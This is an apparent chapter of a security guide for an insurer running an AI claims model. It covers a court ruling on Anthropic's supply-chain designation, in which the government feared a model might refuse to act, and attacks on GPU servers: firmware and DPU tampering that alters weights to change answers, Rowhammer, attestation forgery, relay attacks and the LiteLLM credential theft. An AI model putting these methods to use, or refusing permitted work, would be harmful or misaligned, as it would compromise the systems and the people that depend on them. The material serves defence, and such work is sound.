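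On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld one of the designations two to one. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version for government customers, after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's finding that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might fail to engage.

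The majority did not require malicious intent. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the majority read the statute as covering any supplier whose actions could deny or limit functions that the government considers necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries and that the law was not meant for a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

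A federal court in California had ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the other designation was invalid under its statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements about AI policy. That case concerned a different statute, so the designation upheld in Washington remains in force, and defence contractors must still comply with it.

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The company also says that it got no hearing before the designation and that the Pentagon was punishing it for its speech. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed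 the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the full court would probably take the case. News outlets had reported no decision by early December.

For a customer planning for failure, the majority has a point about motive, because a claims agent that stops working is equally useless whether its supplier acted from malice or principle. But every developer shapes its model through training, so a customer can't decide which supplier to avoid based on that power alone. Running a fixed copy on the customer's own servers prevents later changes but keeps whatever the developer trained into the model. The contractors' position also shows that a customer can lose a model because of a government order that its supplier opposed. The insurer can prepare for all these problems by keeping a second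 model from another developer, tested on the same claims, and enough trained staff to handle urgent claims while it switches.

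## Securing the servers, firmware and software that run the model

If the insurer runs the model on rented GPUs instead of buying answers from a host, it knows which files it loaded but not whether the model in memory still matches them. The hash check ends before the weights reach the GPU, and anything with enough access to the machine can change them afterwards. This weakness starts with the hardware. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes a report by the security company Eclypsium that calls it an "integrity gap".

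### The second computer in every server

Most data-centre servers contain a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC). Administrators use it to restart the server, view its screen remotely and install firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware. The BMC works even when the server is off. It runs independently of the operating system, so security software on the server usually can't monitor it.

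NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's researchers examined a widely used BMC firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI). They found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine.

Because of a flaw that has been public since 2013, the baseboard management controller (BMC) gives a hash of a user's password to anyone who knows the username. The attacker can then guess the password offline. The BMC also leaked usernames, because it compared each guess with the real name letter by letter and stopped at the first mistake, so a slightly slower reply meant that more letters were right. Through a different flaw, an attacker without a username could run code on the BMC by submitting an overlong entry at login.

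The researchers used the BMC to open the server's remote screen, change its start-up settings and get a command prompt on the main machine without a password. Secure Boot, which makes a server refuse unapproved start-up software, was already off. The researchers confirmed that the BMC could also switch it off by writing to the chip that stores the server's firmware settings. An intruder with the same access to the insurer's server could change the weights, the claims and the log.

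Attackers already exploit flaws in BMC firmware. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware that lets an attacker bypass the login, and in June the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws known to be exploited. Cybersecurity News reported that it was the first BMC flaw on that list.

Malicious firmware can also remain on a server after the customer who installed it leaves. According to Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability*, the company showed in 2019 how an implant in a BMC survives when a cloud provider reinstalls the operating system and rents the server to another customer. Binarly, which also sells firmware security, has since found two flaws in Supermicro BMCs that let an implant persist in the same way.

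NVIDIA advises putting BMCs on an isolated network, patching them promptly and logging every login and firmware change. An unexplained change to a firmware hash or start-up setting may be the only sign of a break-in. On a rented server, only the cloud provider can see such changes, so the insurer has to require checks for them in its contract.

### Changing a model's answers while it runs

On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium published a demonstration, done with NVIDIA, in which tampering with a server changed a model's answers. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes two examples. In one, the altered model gave a far higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

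The attack relies on direct memory access, which lets a device in the server read and write main memory without going through the processor. One such device is the data processing unit (DPU), a small computer that handles the server's network traffic. An attacker who controls the DPU can find the weights in memory and overwrite some of them in under a minute. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) says that traditional security controls do not detect such a compromise. This is plausible, because those controls mostly watch files and programs, and the attack changes no file and starts no program on the server.

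The attacker first needs network access to the DPU or the BMC, and certain protections must be off. NVIDIA said the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block this path. The main such protection is the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts each device to its own part of memory. But taking over a DPU is realistic. In *Bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Lyakhov presented malicious start-up software for NVIDIA's BlueField 3 DPU and used it to attack the host's memory.

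Eclypsium sells hardware and firmware checks to AI cloud providers, so it gains if they worry about hardware. It has also belonged to NVIDIA's startup programme since December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025). But CNN asked two independent hardware specialists to review the findings, and both found them credible. One said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks. The target is new, since earlier attackers mostly wanted passwords and keys.

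The published examples are dramatic, but a more careful attacker would choose a less noticeable change. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's example of a coding model that starts to write weaker security checks. A model that assesses insurance claims could similarly become slightly more lenient on water damage.

Re-hashing the files on disk wouldn't reveal such a change, because the files are still correct. The insurer could instead re-run some of the day's inputs on a trusted copy every night and compare the answers, as it would for a hosted model. This should catch a broad shift in the model's decisions but could easily miss a change that depends on a rare trigger. Reloading the weights restores the correct model until the intruder alters it again.

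### Flipping bits in GPU memory

An attacker can also alter GPU memory without controlling the server. Memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading a row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows next to it. This is normally harmless, because the memory refreshes every row about 30 times a second. But a program that reads the same rows fast enough can drain a neighbouring cell before its next refresh, which flips the bit. This technique, called Rowhammer, lets a program change memory it has no permission to write to.

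Modern memory chips detect rows with unusually heavy use and refresh their neighbours early. Attackers get around this by also reading many decoy rows, until the chip can no longer track the rows used in the attack.

A single flipped bit can ruin a weight. A common 16-bit format stores each weight as a sign, a power of two and a fraction. The weight 0.125 is 2⁻³. Flipping the highest exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, so the weight becomes 2¹³, or 8,192. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead changes the weight to about 0.1251. The insurer's 4-bit copy limits the damage from a flip in one stored number. With a scale of 0.02, that weight changes by at most 0.16. But a flip in a block's scale can spoil every weight in the block.

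*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6, a type of memory common in workstation cards. Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that one flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. An insurer would notice within the hour if its claims model were damaged that badly, so the attack is better suited to sabotage than to fraud.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can use bit flips to take over a machine. A GPU keeps page tables, which map the addresses a program uses to places in physical memory. The attacker gets one of its own page-table entries placed in a memory row where it can flip bits. The flip makes the entry point to another page table, which the attacker can then edit to read and write all of the GPU's memory, including memory used by other people's programs.

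Lin and colleagues used this access to copy a language model's weights. They also changed one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which reduced image models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. This did not alter the weights, so checking them in memory would not have detected the attack. With the IOMMU switched on, they also gained full control of the host by corrupting data that the GPU's driver trusts. Two other attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also take over the host but need the IOMMU to be off. Schneier notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that the IOMMU is off by default.

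The main defence has been error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits alongside the data. On these cards, one extra byte for every 16 bytes is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. If three bits flip, ECC can correct the data wrongly without warning. ECC slows some work by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that leave it off by default.

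ECC stopped every attack until Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to hammer the important rows much harder than the decoys. These are the bit flips with ECC off, and what each attack achieved:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte, RTX A6000 | What the attacker gains | Does ECC stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Can wreck a model's accuracy | Yes |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host, if the IOMMU is off | Yes |
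| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host; copies of weights and keys | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host, if the IOMMU is off | Yes |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Can crash the GPU or gain higher privileges | No |

GPUThor also works on the A4000, A4500 and A5000. The A5000 had more than three times as many bit flips per gigabyte as the A6000. With ECC on, the attack crashed the A6000 about once an hour. Even a detected error can help the attacker, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting it. The attacker's program can use the corrupted data in that time.

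ECC is still worth having because it blocks the four weaker attacks and the GPU counts every error it corrects. A sudden rise in that count is a reason to find out what else is running on the card. The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU, so the insurer removes the easiest way to do that by renting whole GPUs. It could also choose cards with HBM, the memory in most large data-centre GPUs. *GPUBreach* reported in May 2026 that nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on HBM cards, though NVIDIA's notice suggests that several newer generations of GPU may be affected.

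### Sharing a host with strangers

Cloud providers often run several customers' programs in containers on one machine. A container packages a program with the files it needs, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel, or in the software that connects containers to the GPU, can let one customer break out of a container and access the host machine and other customers' data. In July 2025 the security company Wiz described such a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which an attacker could exploit with a container built from a three-line file.

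NVIDIA describes a safer arrangement in which each group of containers runs inside a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A program that escapes its container is still inside the virtual machine and needs a second flaw to reach the host. An escape may show up as an unfamiliar program on the host or as a container opening files outside its own folder, but usually only the provider can see either.

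Data can also pass from one customer to the next through disks, GPU memory or firmware. Eclypsium recommends scanning and cleaning the hardware after every session. The insurer can protect its data on the disks without relying on the provider by encrypting everything it stores and destroying the key when it leaves.

Attackers sometimes don't need an escape because the operator has left a management tool open to the internet. Ray, a popular program for spreading AI work over many machines, was designed for trusted networks and ran any job it received. In 2024 the security company Oligo found that attackers were using exposed Ray servers to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. In 2026 the security company Lava found more than 2,000 GPU servers, belonging to about 300 organizations, that exposed an NVIDIA monitoring tool without a login. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked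 AI offline* reports that the tool revealed what hardware each organization had and how busy it was. A flaw also let strangers crash the tool, which would have left operators unable to see what their GPUs were doing. NVIDIA has released a fix.

### The LiteLLM compromise

The insurer's plan to keep a second model ready requires software that can send each claim to either model. Many companies use LiteLLM, an open-source program that provides one interface to models from many suppliers. It is an attractive target for attackers because it usually holds the access keys for all of those models.

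The attack on LiteLLM began on 19 March 2026, when a group known as TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a widely used program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy without pinning it to a particular version, so it fetched the tampered one. The tampered version gave the attackers the credential that LiteLLM's developers used to publish on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages.

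On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The harmful code in the first ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. The second added a file of a type Python reads at every startup, so the code ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

The code collected SSH keys (which allow remote logins), cloud credentials, database passwords, API keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's. Inside a cluster run by Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines, it also tried to read the cluster's secrets and install itself on every machine.

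A bug in the malicious file exposed the attack. The file started a new Python process, which read the same file and started another, until the computer ran out of memory. An engineer at the AI company FutureSearch investigated one such crash and traced it to LiteLLM, which another tool had installed as a dependency. PyPI blocked the two versions the same day, but without the bug the theft could have gone on much longer.

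Checking the package's hash against PyPI would not have protected anyone who installed either malicious version, because PyPI had computed the hash from the malicious file. Users who had pinned an earlier version were safe, as were those who ran LiteLLM's official container image, which used pinned packages. The malicious versions had no matching release in LiteLLM's public source code, so a rule requiring every package to have a signed build record linking it to its source would have blocked both.

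### A hardening sequence for the insurer

No single setting would have stopped all of these attacks. The insurer should start with the steps it can take alone, because negotiating the others with its cloud provider will probably take weeks. NIST, the US standards agency, published a longer checklist in May 2026, SP 800-234, which adapts 60 existing controls to the high-performance computers that run AI.

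1. Build a minimal image. The container for the claims agent needs the serving program and its libraries. It doesn't need a compiler, an SSH server or a package installer, all of which are useful to an intruder.
2. Pin every package by version and hash, including the packages that other packages bring in and the tools in the build system. Wait a few days before adopting a new release, unless it fixes an urgent flaw. Most users who had waited even one day would have missed the malicious LiteLLM versions.
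3. Separate the credentials. The serving program should be able to read the weights but not replace them, and it shouldn't hold the key that authorizes payments. The build system should receive a publishing credential only for the step that publishes. If the insurer finds a malicious package, it should replace every secret that the package could have read, whether or not there are signs of theft.
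4. Limit outbound traffic to a short list of addresses. This would have stopped LiteLLM's code from delivering what it stole, and the blocked attempt would have appeared in the log.
5. Re-hash the weights in storage every day and each time the serving program loads them. Keep the list of correct hashes on another system, so that an intruder can't change both.
6. Record a firmware baseline, which is a list of the approved version and hash for each BMC, DPU, GPU and network card. The provider should compare every server with it before the insurer moves in and after each repair. A compromised BMC could report the hash of the old firmware, so the comparison needs evidence from hardware that the BMC doesn't control.
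7. Ask the provider to confirm in writing that ECC, the IOMMU and Secure Boot are on. The insurer can check ECC for itself with NVIDIA's standard command-line tool.
8. Agree how the provider cleans a server between customers. It should erase disks, clear GPU memory and reinstall firmware from a trusted copy, because an ordinary reinstallation of the operating system leaves the firmware as it was.

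### Who might steal the weights

Most of these steps also make the weights harder to steal. How much further to go depends on who might want them. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND. Each level should be enough to stop a certain class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough resources for one operation |
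|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One hobbyist, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

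The levels are for companies that develop the most advanced models, whose weights may justify a billion-dollar operation to steal them. The insurer's base model is free to download, but its fine-tuned copy is sensitive because it may have memorized names and addresses from the 20,000 claims. A thief could also test thousands of invented claims on the stolen copy without the insurer noticing, then submit only those the model approved.

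Limiting the volume of outbound traffic works particularly well against this kind of theft because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, someone could copy the insurer's 35 gigabytes of weights in under five minutes. The insurer's 300 decisions a day amount to about 1.5 megabytes if each takes 5 kilobytes. A cap of 100 megabytes a day would leave room for those decisions, but copying the model would take 350 days. The cap does not protect a backup on another system or stop an employee who can download the files to a laptop, so the insurer should also keep few copies and let few people read them.

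Level 2 is probably a sensible target for the insurer as a whole. Because the agent pays out money and fraudsters can recruit staff, the insurer should also add level 3's protections against insiders, such as requiring two people to approve any export of the weights. Levels 4 and 5 would cost far more than the insurer could lose through a claims model.

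## Using hardware to prove what a remote machine is running

Several of the hardening steps end with the insurer asking its cloud provider for a written assurance. Remote attestation replaces part of that assurance with a report signed by the server's chips. The insurer can then check remotely what software a rented machine started with, and can keep its fine-tuned model encrypted until the check succeeds.

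The report comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor designed so that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or alter its memory. On cloud servers, a TEE usually contains a complete virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this virtual machine's memory with a key that is unavailable to the hypervisor, the program that divides a server into virtual machines. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU. With this protection, an intruder who took over the server's network hardware, as in Eclypsium's demonstration, should be unable to change the weights.

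### From a key in the chip to a decrypted model

Suppose the insurer's eight GPUs are NVIDIA B200s in one server with an AMD EPYC 9005 processor. The fine-tuned model is encrypted on the server's disk, and the insurer keeps the decryption key on a small computer in its own office, the key server. Each time the rented server starts, the following happens:

1. Each chip already has a signing key. NVIDIA fuses one into every GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software. AMD's processors derive theirs from a secret in the chip and the version of the firmware. The manufacturers certify the matching public keys, so anyone can check a signature.
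2. The processor measures the start-up software. A small security processor inside the AMD chip hashes the virtual machine's initial memory before it runs. This hash is the measurement. It doesn't cover programs still on the disk, so the start-up software has to include their hashes and refuse to run anything else.
3. The key server sends a random number, called a challenge. The new report must contain it, so an attacker can't reuse last month's report.
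4. The chips sign their reports. The processor's report contains the measurement, the firmware version, the challenge and settings such as whether debugging is on. Each GPU reports its own firmware and whether confidential mode is on.
5. The key server compares the reports with expected values. The insurer built the software image, so it can calculate the correct measurement in advance, for example with sev-snp-measure, an open-source tool listed in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). NVIDIA publishes reference values for its GPUs and runs a service that checks reports against them.
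6. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key into the confidential virtual machine. The software there decrypts the model, checks the files against the hashes the insurer signed after fine-tuning, and loads them.

### One report accepted and one refused

Suppose the provider offers the insurer two such servers, and their reports (with invented values) look like this:

| Item | Expected value | Server A | Server B |
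|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Valid, certified by AMD and NVIDIA | Valid | Valid |
| Challenge | 7f3a… | 7f3a… | 7f3a… |
| Measurement | c41e… | c41e… | c41e… |
| Debugging | Off | Off | Off |
| SEV-SNP firmware version | 5 or higher | 5 | 4 |
| GPUs in confidential mode with approved firmware | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Decision | | Release the key | Refuse |

Server B's measurement is correct, but the insurer can't rely on it. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives version 5 as the minimum for this processor series, because earlier firmware has a flaw that lets a malicious host forge the measurement.

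The most likely explanation is that Server B's provider is late with an update. The key server should log the refusal and keep the key. The insurer can process its claims on Server A until the provider updates Server B, which can then send a new report.

### What a valid report leaves out

The approved software may itself be faulty. If the insurer had unknowingly built the malicious version of LiteLLM into its image, it would have calculated the expected measurement from that image, and the key server would have released the key. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, where they define a trusted computer as one that aims to guarantee that a program does what it is told, provided somebody built the program correctly.

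A backdoored model's files have hashes like any others, and a TEE protects them from changes just as well as it protects a clean model's.

The measurement also describes only the moment of launch. If an attacker uses a malformed request to take over the serving program on Tuesday, Wednesday's report will contain the same measurement as Monday's. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so it doesn't slow down individual requests. The insurer can limit the damage by restarting the server every night from the measured image, which removes an intruder who has changed only the running software.

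Attestation doesn't keep the service available either. The provider can switch the server off at any time, and a strict key server can cause an outage if somebody forgets to update its list of expected values.

### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads on the same server with confidential mode on and off. The server had Intel processors and eight B200s. The cost varied greatly with the workload and the software:

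| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| 72-billion-weight model at 4 bits, one GPU, patched software | Usually about 1% of throughput, at worst 6.5% |
| 229-billion-weight model, four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% of throughput |
| The same model on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% of throughput |
| The same model on eight GPUs, short answers | 14% of throughput |
| 8-billion-weight model, one GPU, standard software | 34% to 39% of throughput |
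| Training a 41-billion-weight model at 16 bits, eight GPUs | 13% more time |
| The same training at 8 bits | 24% more time |

The GPUs calculate about as fast in confidential mode as in normal mode, and almost all the extra time is spent on communication. Each instruction from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it travels through an encrypted channel. In one test, the software sent about 185 instructions for each step of generating text, which should add about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that normally took 4.51 milliseconds. Software that bundles many instructions into one avoids most of this delay.

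The loss of 34% to 39% has a related cause. Standard software copies each new piece of text back to the processor while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish, unless a patch moves the copying to a separate worker. Confidential mode also encrypts traffic between GPUs, and no patch removes the resulting slowdown.

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. Its own results, for a 397-billion-weight model on newer B300 GPUs, show throughput losses between 1.0% and 7.5%. Only two of the 14 settings tested reached 98%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they probably also have an interest in good results, but they report the bad ones and the settings that caused them.

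The test on the 72-billion-weight model is very close to the insurer's case. The insurer's 4-bit model takes up 35 gigabytes and a B200 has 183 gigabytes of memory, so the insurer can run a separate copy on each GPU and avoid traffic between them. At 300 claims a day, even the standard software would probably be fast enough. Loading the model takes about 10 seconds in confidential mode instead of less than one, but this happens only when the server starts.

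### How a malicious host can forge a report

A TEE is supposed to protect its contents even from the people who run the server. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, defeated that protection on an AMD EPYC 9005 processor using only software. Their attacker controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's start-up firmware. A rogue administrator could have that control, as could an intruder who has taken over the server's management controller.

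SEV-SNP relies on a table in main memory that records who may use each block of memory. AMD's security processor fills in the table when the server turns SEV-SNP on. Its entries travel across the chip's internal network, and the motherboard firmware sets some of the routes. The firmware is meant to lock these routes, but the security processor didn't check that it had. The attack takes advantage of this:

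1. The malicious firmware leaves the routes unlocked.
2. The hypervisor prepares its own version of the table, then redirects the security processor's entries to an address where no device receives them.
3. The security processor finishes without noticing, and the attacker's table remains in place.
4. The hypervisor can now overwrite memory that should be off limits, including the place where the security processor stores each virtual machine's measurement.

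To deceive the insurer, the attacker would start the genuine image, copy its stored measurement, then start an altered image and replace its measurement with the copy. When the key server requests a report, the security processor signs the expected value. The attack worked every time in Schlüter and colleagues' tests.

They also attacked a virtual machine after it had passed attestation, by switching on its debugging mode. The setting is encrypted, so the attacker overwrites it with arbitrary values until one decrypts to "on". Each attempt has a 50% chance of working, and the attack took 1.6 milliseconds on average. The hypervisor could then read and change everything in the virtual machine, which had no way to detect this.

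AMD released fixes for its server processors in November and December 2025, several months before the flaw became public. The fixes cover the generation Schlüter and colleagues tested and two older ones. The provider is responsible for installing them, but the insurer can require them through the minimum firmware version, which it should expect to raise regularly. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another software attack that can forge reports, this time by tricking the security processor into writing values chosen by the attacker.

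A minimum version is useful only if a server with old firmware can't sign as though it had new firmware. AMD prevents this with a chain of hashes. In simplified form, the chip starts with a secret root seed, and firmware version n gets the seed hashed 255 − n times. Version 5 therefore gets the 250th hash and version 4 the 251st. Hashing version 5's value once more gives version 4's, but nobody can reverse the hash function, so someone who steals version 4's value can't calculate version 5's.

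Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, bypassed the chain by loading old, flawed firmware onto an EPYC 7003 processor and extracting the root seed using only software. With the seed, an attacker can calculate the signing key for every firmware version and forge a report showing whatever version the insurer demands. Shen and Qin demonstrated this only on the 7003 series, the first with SEV-SNP. AMD's certificates identify the processor series, so the insurer can refuse reports from 7003 processors.

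### Physical attacks on memory

Other attacks require physical access to the machine. In 2025, TEE.fail showed that a probe built for under $1,000 and placed between a server's processor and its memory could be used to recover the attestation key of a fully updated Intel server. The attack relies on repeated patterns in the encrypted data, which appear because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. Anyone who has such a key can sign a report for any software, even on a computer with no protection.

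No firmware update changes how the memory encryption works, and manufacturers mostly regard these attacks as outside what they guarantee. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* concerns a different attack that requires access to the motherboard. AMD plans no fix, because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes updates that the company released against another physical attack as an extra precaution.

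An attacker may be able to fake the proof of what the insurer's server is running by using a key stolen from another machine, such as one in a garage. Few people could attach a probe to a server in a guarded data centre unnoticed, but this attack wouldn't require access to that server.

### Reports from the wrong machine

*RATS Security Considerations* (2026), an internet draft, describes a "diversion attack", in which an attacker on the network can use the attestation key of any machine in the world to redirect a connection to that machine. It lists TEE.fail among the cases where researchers have carried out this attack.

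The attack works when the insurer checks what a machine is running but not whose machine it is. Ordinary secure connections use the TLS protocol, in which the server proves its identity with a certificate. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS and on a draft standard, both of which send the attestation report in place of the usual certificate. The insurer should require both the report and the certificate. It should also ask the provider for the identifiers of the processors it rents, and reject reports from any others.

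*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a more general solution, in which the organization that owns a machine vouches for it. The insurer can then reject a report from a machine the provider doesn't own, but it has to trust the provider to stop attackers from attaching probes to its servers.

A separate flaw, CVE-2026-33697, lets an attacker relay a genuine report from the right machine. Many systems include a short-lived key in the report to tie it to the connection. An attacker who steals this key from the rented server and places a computer between the server and the insurer can obtain a valid report over one connection and present it to the insurer over another. Because the attacker has the short-lived key, the insurer accepts the report, and its key server sends the attacker the model's decryption key.

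The flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system, on both AMD and Intel processors, according to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026). Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* reports that the same research found Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast vulnerable to relay attacks too. In September 2026, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues judged that both systems were still vulnerable (*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, 2026). Another company, Privasys, changed its design that month.

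Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the two sides have set up the connection, and including in the report a value derived from a secret that only those two sides share. The attacker's two connections have different secrets, so a report relayed from one to the other would contain the wrong value, and the insurer would refuse it. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) instead proposes tying the report to the server's key material for the current connection and keeping the ordinary certificate as a separate check.

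The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked. Sardar and colleagues call attested connections one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The score may overstate the danger to the insurer, since the attacker must first extract a key from the protected virtual machine. But the attacker can do that without breaking the TEE if the software generates predictable keys. One flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors made them return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success.

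### PAL*M and claims about training

Ordinary attestation identifies the software on a machine but not what the software did. An auditor of the insurer's fine-tuning therefore has to trust the training service's statement that it used the archived file of 20,000 claims. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs the training inside a TEE and puts evidence of its inputs and outputs into the signed report.

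For fine-tuning, PAL*M hashes the base model, the tokenizer, the settings, the dataset and the finished model. It combines these hashes with the name of the operation and a challenge, and the processor signs the result along with the measurement of the PAL*M software. The GPU provides its own report. An auditor can then confirm that approved software produced this model from the hashed inputs, without seeing the inputs themselves.

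Large datasets complicate this because they don't fit in protected memory. The training program reads records from an ordinary disk in random order, and the host could change a record between one reading and the next. PAL*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it and multiplies the results:

H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

Here dᵢ is the record at position i, h is a hash function that produces a number, and q is a large prime. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so reading the records in random order doesn't affect H. If the host changes a record or swaps two of them, H changes.

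Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL*M on a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. Both columns in this table were measured with the TEE on, so the difference is the cost of PAL*M alone:

| Task | Without PAL*M | With PAL*M |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating statistics for a large dataset | 332 minutes | 577 minutes |
| Training GPT-2, a small model | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
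| Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B | 774 seconds | 813 seconds |
| Answering 50 questions in chat sessions | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
| Answering one question | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |

The signed reports take only about a second. For a single question, PAL*M spends about 27 seconds on hashing, mostly on the model's 15 gigabytes. At that speed, hashing the insurer's 35-gigabyte model would take about a minute per claim, or five hours a day for 300 claims. Putting all the claims into one chat session would save most of that time, but the model would then process each claim with the earlier ones in its context, which could affect its decisions.

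PAL*M is therefore better suited to work that happens once, such as fine-tuning, where it adds little overhead. It could also help with compression methods that don't give repeatable results, because whoever compresses a model could attest to the conversion instead of asking others to reproduce it. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL*M on AWQ, a compression method that runs on GPUs.

The system is still a prototype. Its security proof assumes that the hardware works as designed and excludes physical attacks and leaks through side channels, such as timing. Attesting a fine-tuning run also does not show whether the 20,000 claims contained poisoned examples.

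### Public logs of approved software

The insurer knows the right measurement for its server because it built the image. Someone using another company's service sees only a hash of unfamiliar software and can't tell whether it is the right one. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, addresses this with a public log. Apple adds the measurement of every production release to the log and publishes the software images for researchers to inspect. An iPhone encrypts its request so that only servers whose attested software appears in the log can read it.

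Apple can't secretly run a special version for one customer, because that version's measurement would have to appear in the log, and nobody can remove an entry without leaving evidence. The log doesn't prevent Apple from approving harmful software, and it works only if researchers examine the releases. Users also have to trust Apple's hardware, since the company both designs the servers' chips and runs the service.

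If the insurer went back to buying answers from a hosting company, it could ask for a similar log. The host would publish its serving software and the hash of the model, and the insurer would accept reports only from servers that match both. These reports would be much stronger evidence than comparing samples of answers, and they would cover every request, including the one in ten that a dishonest host might send to a cheaper model.

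### When attestation is worth the trouble

Attestation is most useful to an organization that runs confidential workloads on machines it doesn't control and worries more about the provider's software and administrators than about someone physically probing the hardware. The insurer fits that description, so it should use confidential mode if its provider offers it for a modest extra charge.

The larger expense is likely to be staff time. Every change to the virtual machine's software produces a new measurement, and every security notice from AMD or NVIDIA may raise the minimum firmware version. Staff have to update the expected values before each change and decide what to do when a server fails the check outside working hours. The check isn't worth paying for if an insurer would release the key even after a failure. The case is also weaker for a company that runs the model on its own servers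 in a locked room, because the administrators it would be protecting against are its own employees.

Even with attestation, the insurer has to trust AMD and NVIDIA to design their chips properly, guard their certification keys and report flaws promptly. The model passes through both companies' chips, so a serious flaw in either could expose it. The insurer also relies on its provider to keep the servers physically secure and running, and on whoever in its own office maintains the list of expected values, since that person can approve any software. A change to the list should need a second person's approval, like an export of the weights.

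## Keeping tampered material out of training data

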